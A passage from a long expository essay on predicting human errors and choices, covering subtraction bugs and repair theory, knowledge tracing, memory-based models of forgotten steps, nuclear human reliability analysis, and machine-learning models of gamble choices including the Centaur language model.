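In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton proposed that many wrong answers come from correctly following a procedure with a faulty part, which they called a bug, as in a computer program. Brown and VanLehn explained in *Repair Theory* (1980) that saying a pupil has a particular bug means predicting which problems the pupil will get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers, a level of detail that few predictions of human error reach.

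### Finding a pupil's bug

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. Asked for the total length of a journey of 2,975 miles followed by another 1,828, he answered 3,191. He was right to add the two numbers, but his teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing down the 4 from 8 × 6 = 48. Someone who knew how he added could therefore have predicted errors in his multiplication without ever seeing him multiply.

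Finding a bug depends on asking the right questions. The table shows how pupils with five known bugs would answer three problems.

| Procedure | 52 − 37 | 503 − 278 | 503 − 279 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 225 | 224 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 25 | 375 | 376 |
| Changes the zero to 9 but borrows no further | 15 | 325 | 324 |
| Skips the zero and borrows from the hundreds | 15 | 135 | 134 |
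| Adds ten to the units but takes nothing from the zero | 15 | 235 | 234 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger only where borrowing would reach a zero | 15 | 235 | 236 |

The first problem exposes only one of the bugs, because the others affect only borrowing from a zero. The second exposes all five, but the last two produce the same answer. Taking 3 from 8 gives 5, and so does taking 8 from 13, so the units digit is the same whether or not the pupil borrowed. Changing 278 to 279 makes the two answers differ. Writing a good test requires many such choices, and Brown and VanLehn report that even expert teachers find it extremely difficult.

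Brown and Burton's program BUGGY represents a skill as a network of small procedures and reproduces a pupil's errors by replacing one or more of them with a faulty version, called a bug. It was also used as a game in which the computer played a pupil with a hidden bug and people tried to identify the bug. Burton's later program, DEBUGGY, diagnoses pupils' bugs automatically. It runs the known bugs on the problems a pupil has answered, keeps those that reproduce some of the wrong answers, and searches for a combination that accounts for the whole test. It has to allow for careless slips, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5.

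The search is large because bugs can combine. Brown and VanLehn list 89 observed subtraction bugs, which give 3,916 possible pairs and 113,564 possible sets of three. With so many candidates, one is also more likely to fit a short test by accident. Brown and VanLehn guarded against this by accepting a new bug only if it generated every answer on a test.

The subtraction studies covered 2,463 pupils. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) gives the results of one of these studies by school grade. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

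| Grade | No bugs | Stable bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Fourth | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Fifth | 60% | 13% | 27% |

Stable bugs therefore accounted for about 60% of the third-graders who were not bug-free, but only about a third of the fifth-graders who were not. The rest presumably include pupils whose bugs changed during the test and pupils whose errors matched nothing in the catalogue. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* similarly reports that diagnostic systems for subtraction failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. It compared diagnosis from wrong answers with a broader clinical assessment of what children knew about mathematics, found the two unrelated, and judged the clinical approach more suitable. That is a serious objection if the purpose is to help the child, but it matters less for prediction, because a program can correctly forecast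 a pupil's next answer without identifying what the pupil fails to understand about numbers.

A bug that predicts every digit of a pupil's answers may still misdescribe how the pupil thinks. VanLehn stresses that bugs are only a notation for systematic errors and do not explain them. A catalogue of bugs also can't predict an error that nobody has recorded, and each skill needs its own catalogue. Researchers found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

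### Predicting which bugs exist

Brown and VanLehn wanted to derive the catalogue from a few principles. Their repair theory starts from a pupil who knows only part of the correct procedure. On some problems the pupil reaches an impasse, where the next step seems impossible. A computer program would stop there, but a pupil taking a test tends to improvise a way past it, which they call a repair.

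Suppose a pupil has no rule for borrowing and has to work out 425 − 283, whose answer is 142. The units column gives 2. In the tens column the pupil has to take 8 from 2 and is stuck. Four simple repairs lead to four different answers:

| Repair | Answer |
|---|---|
| Skip the column | 2, a gap, then 2 |
| Give up on the problem | 2 |
| Swap the digits and take 2 from 8 | 262 |
| Count down from 2, run out of numbers and write 0 | 202 |

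Pupils have shown all four of these bugs. The theory generates others by removing different rules from the correct procedure and applying the same repairs to the resulting impasses. Some missing rules cause no impasse. For example, a pupil who lacks only the rule for continuing to borrow after changing a zero to 9 writes 325 for 503 − 278 without getting stuck.

The theory also includes critics, which are rules pupils use to reject repairs whose results look wrong. One critic forbids a gap in the middle of an answer. Pupils check only the immediate result of a repair, so they may choose one that leads to a second impasse. Brown and VanLehn had found no bug that required more than three repairs.

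Brown and VanLehn realised that a theory could cover every observed bug by generating every possible procedure. They therefore also counted the star-bugs it generated, which are procedures so absurd that experienced diagnosticians agree no pupil would follow them. One star-bug is to borrow correctly, even from a zero, but work on only the units column. A good theory should generate the real bugs and no star-bugs. This test relies partly on expert opinion, but it can show that a theory is wrong.

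It also forces compromises. The critic that forbids gaps was needed to exclude a star-bug in which a pupil borrows and then leaves the column blank, but it also excludes the first bug in the table above, which real pupils have.

The theory generated 33 procedures from one version of correct subtraction. Of these, 21 were known bugs, one was a star-bug, one was a correct way to subtract and ten had not yet been seen in pupils. Only 16 were known bugs when Brown and VanLehn first tested the theory three months earlier, so it had predicted some errors before they were seen.

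Those 21 bugs were less than a quarter of the 89 in the catalogue. Brown and VanLehn could generate 43 by letting pupils get stuck under nine additional conditions, such as whenever the top digit was zero. They left this extension out of the theory because they had chosen the conditions to fit the data. The extension also produced about 180 procedures, and they did not know how many were star-bugs. Setting noise separately for each option, or mental effort separately for each error, also left room to choose values that fit the data. Repair theory limits this freedom by requiring every repair to work at every impasse, unless a critic or an impossible step rules it out. Adding a repair to explain one bug therefore makes the theory predict many others.

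Even the 21 successes give limited evidence about how pupils reason. Brown and VanLehn explicitly do not claim that a pupil once knew the whole procedure and then forgot a rule. They remove rules only as a compact way to describe incomplete knowledge, and in their theory two different gaps sometimes produce the same bug.

### Where the gaps come from

Lessons partly explain why pupils develop particular bugs. One bug, known since at least 1926, makes pupils borrow from the leftmost column whichever column they are working on. For 365 − 109 they write 166 instead of 256. VanLehn found it in six of 375 pupils with bugs. The pupils in his sample used textbooks that introduced borrowing with two-column problems, such as 65 − 19. In these problems, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, so pupils can't tell from the examples which rule to follow.

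VanLehn proposes that pupils remember both descriptions. On a three-column problem the descriptions point to different columns, so the pupil gets stuck. The pupil may then drop the requirement that the column be next to the current one, which produces the bug, drop the requirement that it be leftmost, which gives the correct answer, or skip the step, which gives 266. A predictor who knew only what the pupil had studied could narrow the likely answers to these three before seeing any of the pupil's work.

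Some gaps in pupils' knowledge are harder to trace to their lessons. Textbooks teach borrowing across a zero as a single step, but some pupils change the zero to 9 and do nothing more. In an earlier chapter on repair theory, VanLehn concludes that these pupils either learned only part of the step or forgot the rest.

### When a pupil's bug changes

Some pupils had one bug on the first of two tests and a different one on the second, a few days later. Others changed bugs during a single test. Researchers had at first assumed that a bug was as permanent as the rest of a pupil's procedure, and Brown and VanLehn write that they first reacted to signs of these changes with "shock and disbelief".

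Repair theory's explanation is that the gap in the pupil's knowledge stays the same, but the pupil repairs it in different ways. If so, a pupil should switch only between bugs that arise from the same impasse. Brown and VanLehn made this prediction when they had only anecdotal evidence, and VanLehn reports that later data supported it. One third-grader correctly solved four problems with simple borrowing, then missed two that required borrowing from a zero. On the first, the pupil crossed out the zero but took nothing from it. On the second, the pupil reached the same point, went back to the units column and took the smaller digit from the larger.

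Another pupil in VanLehn's data used all three repairs to the leftmost-column impasse on one test. The pupil skipped the step on the first three problems where the impasse arose, borrowed correctly on the next two, and borrowed from the leftmost column on the remaining seven. Someone who always predicted a repeat of the previous repair would have been right on nine of the eleven problems after the first. This is only one pupil, but it suggests that recent answers help predict the next one even when no single bug explains the whole test.

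Instability weakens the original claim that a diagnosis predicts every digit. A pupil with a stable bug can produce only one set of answers to a test, apart from slips. If a pupil chooses freely among three repairs on each of twelve problems, more than half a million sets of answers fit the theory. That is still a tiny fraction of the answers a pupil could write, but many more tests will fit by chance than if the bug were stable. DEBUGGY gives no diagnosis for pupils who switch between repairs, and Brown and VanLehn found examples only by examining the tests by hand.

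Some pupils had the same bug two days later, and a few had it six months later. According to repair theory, pupils improvise, but this does not explain why they would improvise the same way every time. VanLehn points out that certain stable bugs require two different repairs at two different impasses. Pupils with these bugs know both repairs and still choose consistently, so knowing only one repair may explain some stable bugs but not all of them.

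VanLehn later suggested that pupils learn from their own repairs as they would from a teacher's example. A pupil who gets past an impasse by swapping the digits may come to treat this as the rule, making the bug stable, while one who pays no attention to the repair will improvise again next time. VanLehn called most of this account speculation and had not built a working simulation of it. To predict whether a bug will last, one would also need to know which repairs the pupil noticed, and a test paper doesn't record that.

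The theory is even weaker at predicting how common each bug is. Brown and VanLehn suggest multiplying the probability of the impasse by the probability of the repair, but only about a dozen bugs were common enough for a reliable comparison. Multiplication also can't predict which bugs occur together. Changing a zero to 9 without borrowing further is much more common on its own than skipping over the zero, but among pupils who also write 0 − 7 as 7, skipping over the zero is more common.

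### Tracking skills instead of bugs

Many tutoring programs avoid these difficulties by predicting only whether the next answer will be right. The standard method, knowledge tracing, keeps an estimate of the probability that a pupil has learned each skill. Its best-known version, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, predicts a correct answer with probability

P(correct) = L · (1 − s) + (1 − L) · g

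where L is the probability that the pupil knows the skill, s is the probability of a slip by someone who knows it, and g is the probability of a correct guess by someone who does not.

If L is 0.5, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 55%. If the pupil answers wrongly, Bayes' rule lowers L to 0.11. If a pupil who lacks the skill has a 10% chance of learning it before the next problem, the model then raises L to 0.20, and the predicted chance of a correct answer to that problem is 34%.

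The calculation is the same whether the pupil wrote 375 or 325. If borrowing is treated as one skill, the model predicts that both pupils will have trouble with 52 − 37, but their bugs imply that the pupil who wrote 375 will answer 25 and the other will get it right. Treating borrowing from a zero as a separate skill would correct the prediction for the second pupil, but the model would still not predict the digits of a wrong answer. Newer versions replace the formula with a neural network, which can use more of a pupil's history, but most still predict only whether an answer will be right or wrong.

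Knowledge tracing, however, takes much less work than the subtraction catalogue, which required years of effort and thousands of tests, many of which researchers examined by hand. Knowledge tracing needs a list of skills, a label for each problem and a record of right and wrong answers. From these, a program can estimate four numbers per skill: s, g, the chance of learning and the starting value of L. The method also produces a forecast for every pupil, including those whose errors follow no pattern.

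In 1977, Brown and colleagues accepted that models that describe a pupil with a few numbers are often enough to set the pace of lessons, but objected that they reveal little about the pupil's reasoning and nothing about deep misconceptions. A tutor deciding whether to set another exercise needs to know only whether the pupil is likely to fail, but knowing that the pupil is changing zeros to nines helps the tutor choose an explanation. *The Diagnosing Behaviour of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a review of 40 tutoring programs, found that all of them checked whether a step was correct, and that mathematics tutors diagnosed common errors more often than programming tutors did.

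### Asking a language model to play the pupil

Language models might make errors easier to predict, because someone can describe a bug in a sentence instead of programming it. A teacher could ask a model to play a pupil with a certain misconception, much as researchers ask models to play adults in experiments. This is difficult because the model can subtract correctly but has to keep giving the pupil's wrong answers.

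A system can predict a wrong answer even when it has the information needed to find the right one. BUGGY contains the correct subtraction procedure and produces errors by altering it. Maia-2 predicts weak chess moves while encoding the concepts that would have avoided them. BUGGY runs the altered procedure exactly, but a language model given such a procedure in its instructions may not follow it.

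Subtraction allows a strict test of whether a model follows a pupil's faulty procedure. A model simulating the pupil who changes zeros to nines should answer 325 to 503 − 278 and 15 to 52 − 37. If it answers 225 to the first, it has gone back to the correct procedure. If it gets the second wrong, it is simulating a pupil who is bad at subtraction in general. These two failures can cancel out in a count of wrong answers, so the test has to compare individual answers. It also has to be long enough to catch occasional lapses. A model with an independent 90% chance of following the bug on each problem would match the pupil on all of a 20-problem test only about 12% of the time.

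What success shows depends on how the model learns about the bug. If the instructions spell out the faulty steps, a person has already diagnosed the bug, and the model only has to carry out the procedure. Giving the model several of the pupil's answers and asking for the next one is a harder test, and closer to DEBUGGY's task. The likely bugs should give different answers to the new problem. If a pupil wrote 235 for 503 − 278, neither a language model nor a teacher could tell from that answer alone whether the pupil would write 234 or 236 for 503 − 279.

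## Forgotten steps and operator errors: cognitive architectures and reliability engineering

People also make errors in procedures they know well. Someone who has used a photocopier hundreds of times still occasionally takes the copies and leaves the original on the glass. Unlike a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, this person has learned the procedure correctly and will probably get it right next time.

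In 1981 the psychologist Donald Norman called such errors slips, meaning that the person has the right plan but does something else. He distinguished them from mistakes, in which people do what they intended but the plan was wrong. James Reason later used the term lapse for errors in which memory fails, such as leaving the original behind. Knowing the person's goal doesn't help predict a lapse, because the person wants the original back, knows how to get it and could do so with almost no effort.

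Cognitive psychologists have tried to predict these errors by simulating the person's memory. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants mostly predict them by looking up error rates in tables and adjusting the rates for the circumstances.

### Why the last step is easy to forget

A postcompletion error is forgetting a step that remains after the main goal is achieved. *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) describes a railway crew that finished a day's track work in January 2005 and forgot to set a switch back to its normal position. A freight train carrying chlorine gas took the wrong track and hit a standing train, and nine people died.

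In 1997, Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair proposed an explanation based on working memory, the small store of information that a person can keep in mind at once. Working memory holds the main goal and the steps that serve it, and the main goal keeps those steps active. Once someone using a photocopier has the copies, the main goal stops keeping the remaining step active, and "take the original" may fade before the person acts on it.

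If this is right, people should forget the last step more often when their working memory is under strain. Byrne and Bovair tested this with a computer game in which players switched on a tracker, destroyed an enemy ship and then had to switch the tracker off. Some players also had to remember letters as they played. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) reports that players with a large working memory and a light load forgot to switch the tracker off about 15% of the time, while those with a small working memory and a heavy load forgot about 75% of the time.

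In later experiments with the same game, a signal just before the last step eliminated the error, while a reminder earlier in the task made no reliable difference. Praise, criticism and retraining had no detectable effect beyond practice. The error also disappeared when the game was changed so that players had to switch off the tracker before they could finish. The position of the step therefore seems to matter more than how hard people try.

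### Forgetting as a calculation

Altmann and Trafton (2002) developed a more general theory called memory for goals, which they implemented in ACT-R. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a program with fixed mechanisms for functions such as memory and action. Researchers add the knowledge that a task requires, then run the program to see what it does. Each memory in ACT-R has an activation, which falls with time since the memory was last used and rises when something related acts as a cue. The probability of retrieving the memory is

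P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(activation − threshold) / noise))

*Interrupting Problem Solving* points out that in standard ACT-R the current goal does not decay, so it is always available to the program. Altmann and Trafton changed this by letting goals fade like other memories.

Suppose that five seconds after someone last thought of taking the original, the activation of that goal is 1.0 above the threshold, and the noise is 0.5. The probability of remembering is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. Then a phone call interrupts them for 75 seconds. At ACT-R's usual decay rate, the activation of a memory used only once falls by 0.5 × ln(80/5), or 1.39, over that time. The goal's activation is now 0.39 below the threshold, and the probability of remembering is 32%. A cue that added 1.0 to the activation would raise the probability to 77%.

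This is the noisy-rational formula for a choice between two options, with activation and threshold in place of the values of the actions, and 1/noise in place of β. Because the noise affects what people remember instead of how they compare actions, the model can predict that an error is more likely than the correct action, as it does after the phone call.

According to the memory for goals theory, each step in a familiar procedure cues the next. An interruption just before the last step breaks that link. After an earlier interruption, the person still carries out the second-to-last step, which brings the last one to mind. Li and colleagues predicted that only an interruption just before the last step would make people forget it.

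They tested this with a simulated doughnut machine. Participants set five compartments in a fixed order, switching each one on before setting it. They then read a completion report and cleaned the machine. In some trials, 75 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted them. The table gives error rates for 31 people.

| Error | Just after an interruption | Later after an interruption | No interruption |
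|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to clean the machine | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Doing the steps in the wrong order | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Not switching on a compartment before using it | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

The first two rows fit the prediction, but the differences in the third are small enough to be chance. Li and colleagues had expected this, because switching on a compartment is an extra demand of the machine and not a natural part of making doughnuts. But they acknowledge that memory for goals doesn't distinguish between steps in this way, so it does not explain the result. This is a large gap in the theory, because participants failed to switch on a compartment 172 times and forgot to clean the machine only 56 times.

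In a second experiment, the machine needed cleaning in only a third of the trials. When it did, people forgot to clean it 27% of the time, compared with 16% in the first experiment. This fits the theory, in which less practised steps have lower activation. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people took longer to resume a puzzle after a longer interruption, as expected if activation decays over time. People also took longer after a more complex interruption, so time is probably not the only cause of the delay.

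*Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* describes a simulation that draws on several of these ideas. The simulation reproduced the effects of interruptions and memory load on postcompletion errors, as well as the rates at which people repeated or skipped other steps. It used a single model for several tasks and kinds of error, which is harder than building one for each, but the experimental results were already known.

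### Looking up error rates

A nuclear engineer may need to know how likely a crew is to miss a step during an emergency. The field of human reliability analysis estimates such probabilities. One of its oldest methods, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch. The analyst looks up an error probability for each step, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results in a tree of possible successes and failures.

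THERP also assumes that one failure can make the next more likely. If a step has a 1% chance of failure on its own but depends heavily on an earlier step that failed, the method raises that chance to (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 50%.

HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Jerry Williams introduced in 1985, is quicker because it usually treats the task as a whole. The analyst assigns it to one of nine general types, with base error rates from 0.00002 to 0.55, then chooses from a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect applies:

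error probability = base rate × the product of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1] over all the conditions

For example, HEART's base rate for restoring a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking, is 0.003. A shortage of time can multiply the rate by up to 11, and inexperience by up to 3. Suppose the analyst applies these at proportions of 0.4 and 0.5:

- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
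- Inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2
- Error probability: 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03

The operator should therefore fail about three times in 100. The calculation does not represent anything the operator sees or remembers, or identify which part of the task will go wrong. It also relies heavily on judgement. An analyst who set both proportions at 0.1 would get a failure probability of 0.007, while one who chose 0.8 and 1 would get 0.081, about 11 times as much.

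Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched about 25,000 papers and abstracts for evidence on the multipliers and found 180 papers with suitable data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, but this is limited support because they also kept conditions for which they found no new evidence.

### Testing the rates against operators

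In the 1990s Barry Kirwan had 30 British assessors use THERP, HEART or a third method, JHEDI, to estimate error probabilities that were known from records. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value and 38% within a factor of three. The three methods were about equally accurate. If the true rate is 1%, an estimate within a factor of ten can be anything from 0.1% to 10%. This accuracy is enough to separate very risky tasks from very safe ones but not to rank similar tasks.

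A later test compared predictions with the behaviour of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions without knowing how the crews had done. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results in 2014 as *The International HRA Empirical Study*.

Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest predictions for each action, the rest differed by a factor of about ten in scenarios where the plant lost its normal water supply to the steam generators, and by a factor of about 100 in scenarios where a steam generator tube burst. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic.

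Many of the methods underestimated the error rates for the hardest actions. One team estimated a 2.5% chance of failure for an action that every crew failed. It had assumed that crews following the right emergency procedure would already have understood what was wrong. The team did better with the same method in the water-supply scenarios, where it included the time needed for diagnosis, so the poor estimate came partly from the team's assumption and not only from the method. The study could not generally separate the effects of analyst and method, because most methods were used by only one team.

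The test also could not closely check estimates for easy actions. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%, so almost any low estimate would pass.

The study also cast doubt on the idea that one failure makes another more likely. In the harder water-supply scenario, 7 of 10 crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all 7 started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams had used THERP's rule for dependent failures and predicted too many second failures. The rule does not account for new information the crew receives after the first failure.

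The NRC has since developed a method that gives more attention to how operators think. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a version for assessing events and plant conditions. It separates failures to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and coordinate between teams. It also estimates the chance that operators will run out of time. But it still calculates the probability of each kind of failure from base rates and multipliers, without simulating the crew.

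In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) call IDHEAS-ECA the state of the art but point out that its data come mainly from conventional reactors. Newer reactors rely more on automation, and there is less evidence about their operators' errors. Using a simplified formula and invented data, they estimate that the upper end of the plausible range for an error rate would be about two to four times the lower end, or five to ten times where data are very scarce. These ranges are narrower than the disagreements in the simulator study, but they assume that the formula is right and the analyst has described the situation correctly.

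Language models can now carry out this kind of analysis. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 apply IDHEAS-ECA to burst-tube scenarios and asked two experts on the method to review its work. Such a review can show whether the model applied the method properly, but not whether real crews would fail at the predicted rates.

### Predicting which step will fail, and when

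Evidence on interruptions partly supports using reliability tables to estimate how often people err and process models to predict which step they miss and when. Bell and Williams recommend adding interruption to HEART with a multiplier of at most 4. In the doughnut experiment, an interruption just before cleaning made people about 3.5 times as likely to forget it. But an interruption just before choosing a compartment made order errors about 38 times as likely, and interruptions had no clear effect on failures to switch a compartment on. A single multiplier cannot represent these differences, two of which the memory theory predicts.

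The process models are worse at predicting the overall error rate. Ratwani and Trafton adapted the doughnut task into one about ordering ships. When nothing interrupted them, participants forgot the last step 0.6% of the time, compared with 8.6% in the original task. One likely reason is that they had to complete two practice trials in a row without making the error. More practice should raise activation, so the theory predicts fewer errors, but researchers would have to estimate the threshold and noise from people's behaviour to predict how many fewer.

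In the NRC study, analysts often anticipated what crews did by writing stories about how a crew might go wrong, without running a computer simulation. Their numerical estimates were no better than those from other methods, so knowing how people are likely to fail was not enough to predict how often they would. The stories may still depend on a kind of process model, since an analyst who imagines working through the procedure with a broken gauge is informally simulating the crew.

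A much simpler predictor can sometimes identify the moment of an error. Ratwani and Trafton recorded people's eye movements just before the last step and used a statistical formula to estimate whether they would forget it. Leaving out a term for time, which was not statistically significant, the formula is

log-odds of an error = 0.12 + 0.63 × number of fixations − 5.7 × looked at the button

A fixation is a brief pause of the gaze. The last term is 1 if the person has looked at the button for the final step and 0 if not. After five fixations, the predicted chance of an error is 96% for someone who has not looked at the button and 8% for someone who has.

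In new data from 30 people, the researchers predicted an error whenever the full formula gave a probability of at least 75%. This caught 15 of 18 errors and gave 11 false alarms in 208 correct actions. The formula also worked on a different task, filling orders for shares. *Developing a Predictive Model of Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2009) reports that it ranked a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct action 96% of the time, compared with 97% for a formula fitted to that task.

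The researchers used the memory theories to choose the formula's inputs. More fixations suggest that the goal has had longer to fade, and a look at the button can bring it back to mind. The formula does not simulate memory, so they could make each prediction without running a model of the person.

This test probably makes forgetting look easier to predict than it is. The recordings continued until the person acted, and people usually look at a button before they click it, so the formula may have succeeded partly by detecting that someone was already about to take the correct step. Ratwani and Trafton reply that some people looked at the button and still forgot the step. They also built a system that applied the formula while people worked, and it predicted and prevented errors.

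## Gambles and psychology experiments: models trained on millions of human choices

People regularly choose the gamble that pays less on average, even when they can see every payoff and probability. Psychologists and economists have written many formulas to predict these choices. In recent years they have collected enough data to compare the formulas with neural networks, including a language model trained on over ten million choices from many kinds of experiment.

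### From expected value to prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain payoff of 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them preferred the certain payoff. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so this gamble is worth 3,200. Because that is more than 3,000, a noisy-rational model with money as the goal predicts that people will choose the gamble at least half the time.

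Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, replaces the payoffs and probabilities with the way they seem to the person choosing:

V = Σ π(p) · u(x)

The function u gives the subjective value of a payoff. It flattens as gains grow, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain. The function π gives the weight of a probability, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. With the curves that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains in 1992, u(x) is x to the power 0.88 and an 80% chance has a weight of 0.607. The two options are then worth:

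- $30 for certain: 30^0.88 = 19.9
- An 80% chance of $40: 0.607 × 40^0.88 = 15.6

The certain $30 now looks better, as it did to most people. The same curve gives a 1% chance a weight of about 5.5%, which would help explain why people buy lottery tickets. Like the chess model that looks one move ahead, prospect theory keeps the goal and the noise but uses the values people perceive. It does not describe how people arrive at those values.

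### What networks learned from 9,831 choice problems

Until 2021, the largest set of choices between gambles covered fewer than 300 problems, too few to train a neural network well. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed people's choices in 9,831 problems from a dataset now known as choices13k. Participants' pay depended on the result of one of their chosen gambles, picked at random.

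The researchers trained a series of networks with fewer and fewer restrictions. The most restricted had to follow the formula of expected utility theory, in which people weigh probabilities correctly but value money subjectively, and it could learn only the curve u. The next could also learn π, as in prospect theory. The least restricted could use any function of the two gambles. The researchers tested each network on about 1,000 unseen problems. The table shows how often each model favoured the gamble that most people chose.

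| What the model could learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A curve for payoffs | 81.4% |
| A curve for payoffs and a curve for probabilities | 82.3% |
| Any function of the two gambles | 84.8% |
| When to use each of two payoff curves and two probability curves | 84.2% |

The learned curves for payoffs and probabilities had much the same shape as the ones theorists had proposed, but predicted choices better. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, predicted choices better than the original on samples the size of earlier experiments, but slightly worse on the full dataset.

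Peterson and colleagues compared two networks to test whether people value each gamble separately. The first could use any rule to value a gamble, but had no information about the other gamble. The second received both gambles. Moving from the first network to the second improved predictions more than any other step in the series, whereas it would have brought no advantage if people valued gambles separately.

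The researchers then returned to a formula like prospect theory's and let its curves depend on more information, step by step. Predictions improved only slightly when the value of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble. They improved much more when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles, and adding the probabilities brought little further improvement. How good $10 seems therefore depends largely on what the other gamble could pay.

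An unrestricted network gives little insight into why people choose as they do, so Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems where it most outperformed the older theories. Many of these involved a dominated gamble, meaning one where every outcome is worse than every outcome of the other gamble. Others required weighing a likely loss against high uncertainty. The last model in the table handles both kinds of problem. It blends two payoff curves and two probability curves, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. For dominated gambles, it does not use the curves and instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble. This model was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted network and needed less data.

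Only one of the model's two payoff curves weighs losses more heavily than gains, so the model can predict when people will be unusually averse to losses. But it was fitted only to choices, so it does not show that people switch between two ways of valuing money. A single process that compares payoffs across the gambles might produce the same pattern.

### How much of the predictable behaviour a theory captures

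As with four-in-a-row, judging an accuracy of 82% requires an estimate of how predictable people are. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, by Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), builds such an estimate into a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a simple guess, and the error of a very flexible model fitted to plenty of data serves as an estimate of the lowest achievable error. The four-in-a-row model scored about four-fifths on a similar calculation.

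Guessing would be right half the time for the gambles. If the unrestricted network's 84.8% accuracy is the best achievable, expected utility theory is about 90% complete, meaning that it achieves about 90% of the possible improvement over guessing. Prospect theory is 93% complete and the mixture of curves 98%. These figures overstate the theories' success because accuracy depends only on which option a model favours, not on the shares it predicts. Peterson and colleagues focused on the squared error in those shares, to be consistent with earlier evaluations of such models. A theory's completeness can also fall when someone builds a better predictor, because the theory then captures a smaller part of what is known to be predictable.

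### Giving a learning program a theory to start from

The process model BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) predicts choices by combining a gamble's expected value with four kinds of mental simulation of its possible outcomes. It had been more accurate than competing models on small datasets, but Peterson and colleagues found that their best neural network became more accurate than BEAST as the amount of data grew.

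Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. Their hybrid, BEAST-GB, gives BEAST's prediction and other features based on the theory to a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. BEAST-GB won an open competition to predict choices between gambles. On larger datasets, it also predicted people's choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data.

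The theory helps most when data are scarce, because the trees only have to learn where BEAST goes wrong. A network without a theory has to learn even basic facts from examples, such as that people usually prefer more money to less. The hybrid also carried over well to experiments run under new conditions, where it predicted choices better than assuming that people would choose as they had in an earlier experiment. A theory can therefore improve a network's predictions even if, on its own, it predicts less well than the network. BEAST could be a useful input just because its output varies with people's choices, so its contribution does not prove that people run its four kinds of simulation.

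### Centaur: one model for 160 experiments

Theories of gambling do not predict how people remember lists or learn which slot machine pays best. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all such tasks with a single model, Centaur. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They transcribed every experiment into text by hand, and each transcript follows one participant's session from the instructions to the final choice.

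Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. Binz and colleagues trained it to predict each choice from the text before it, and ignored its predictions of everything else in the transcript. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added a small correction to each layer. Where a layer multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W, the corrected layer computes

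Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets the size of the correction and L₁ and L₂ are tables only eight numbers wide or high. If W had 8,000 rows and columns, it would hold 64 million numbers and the two narrow tables only 128,000. In total, the corrections added 0.15% to the number of parameters, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored its predictions by cross-entropy, where lower is better, and compared it with the original Llama and 14 established models, each designed for a particular kind of task. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data.

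| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure of the task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

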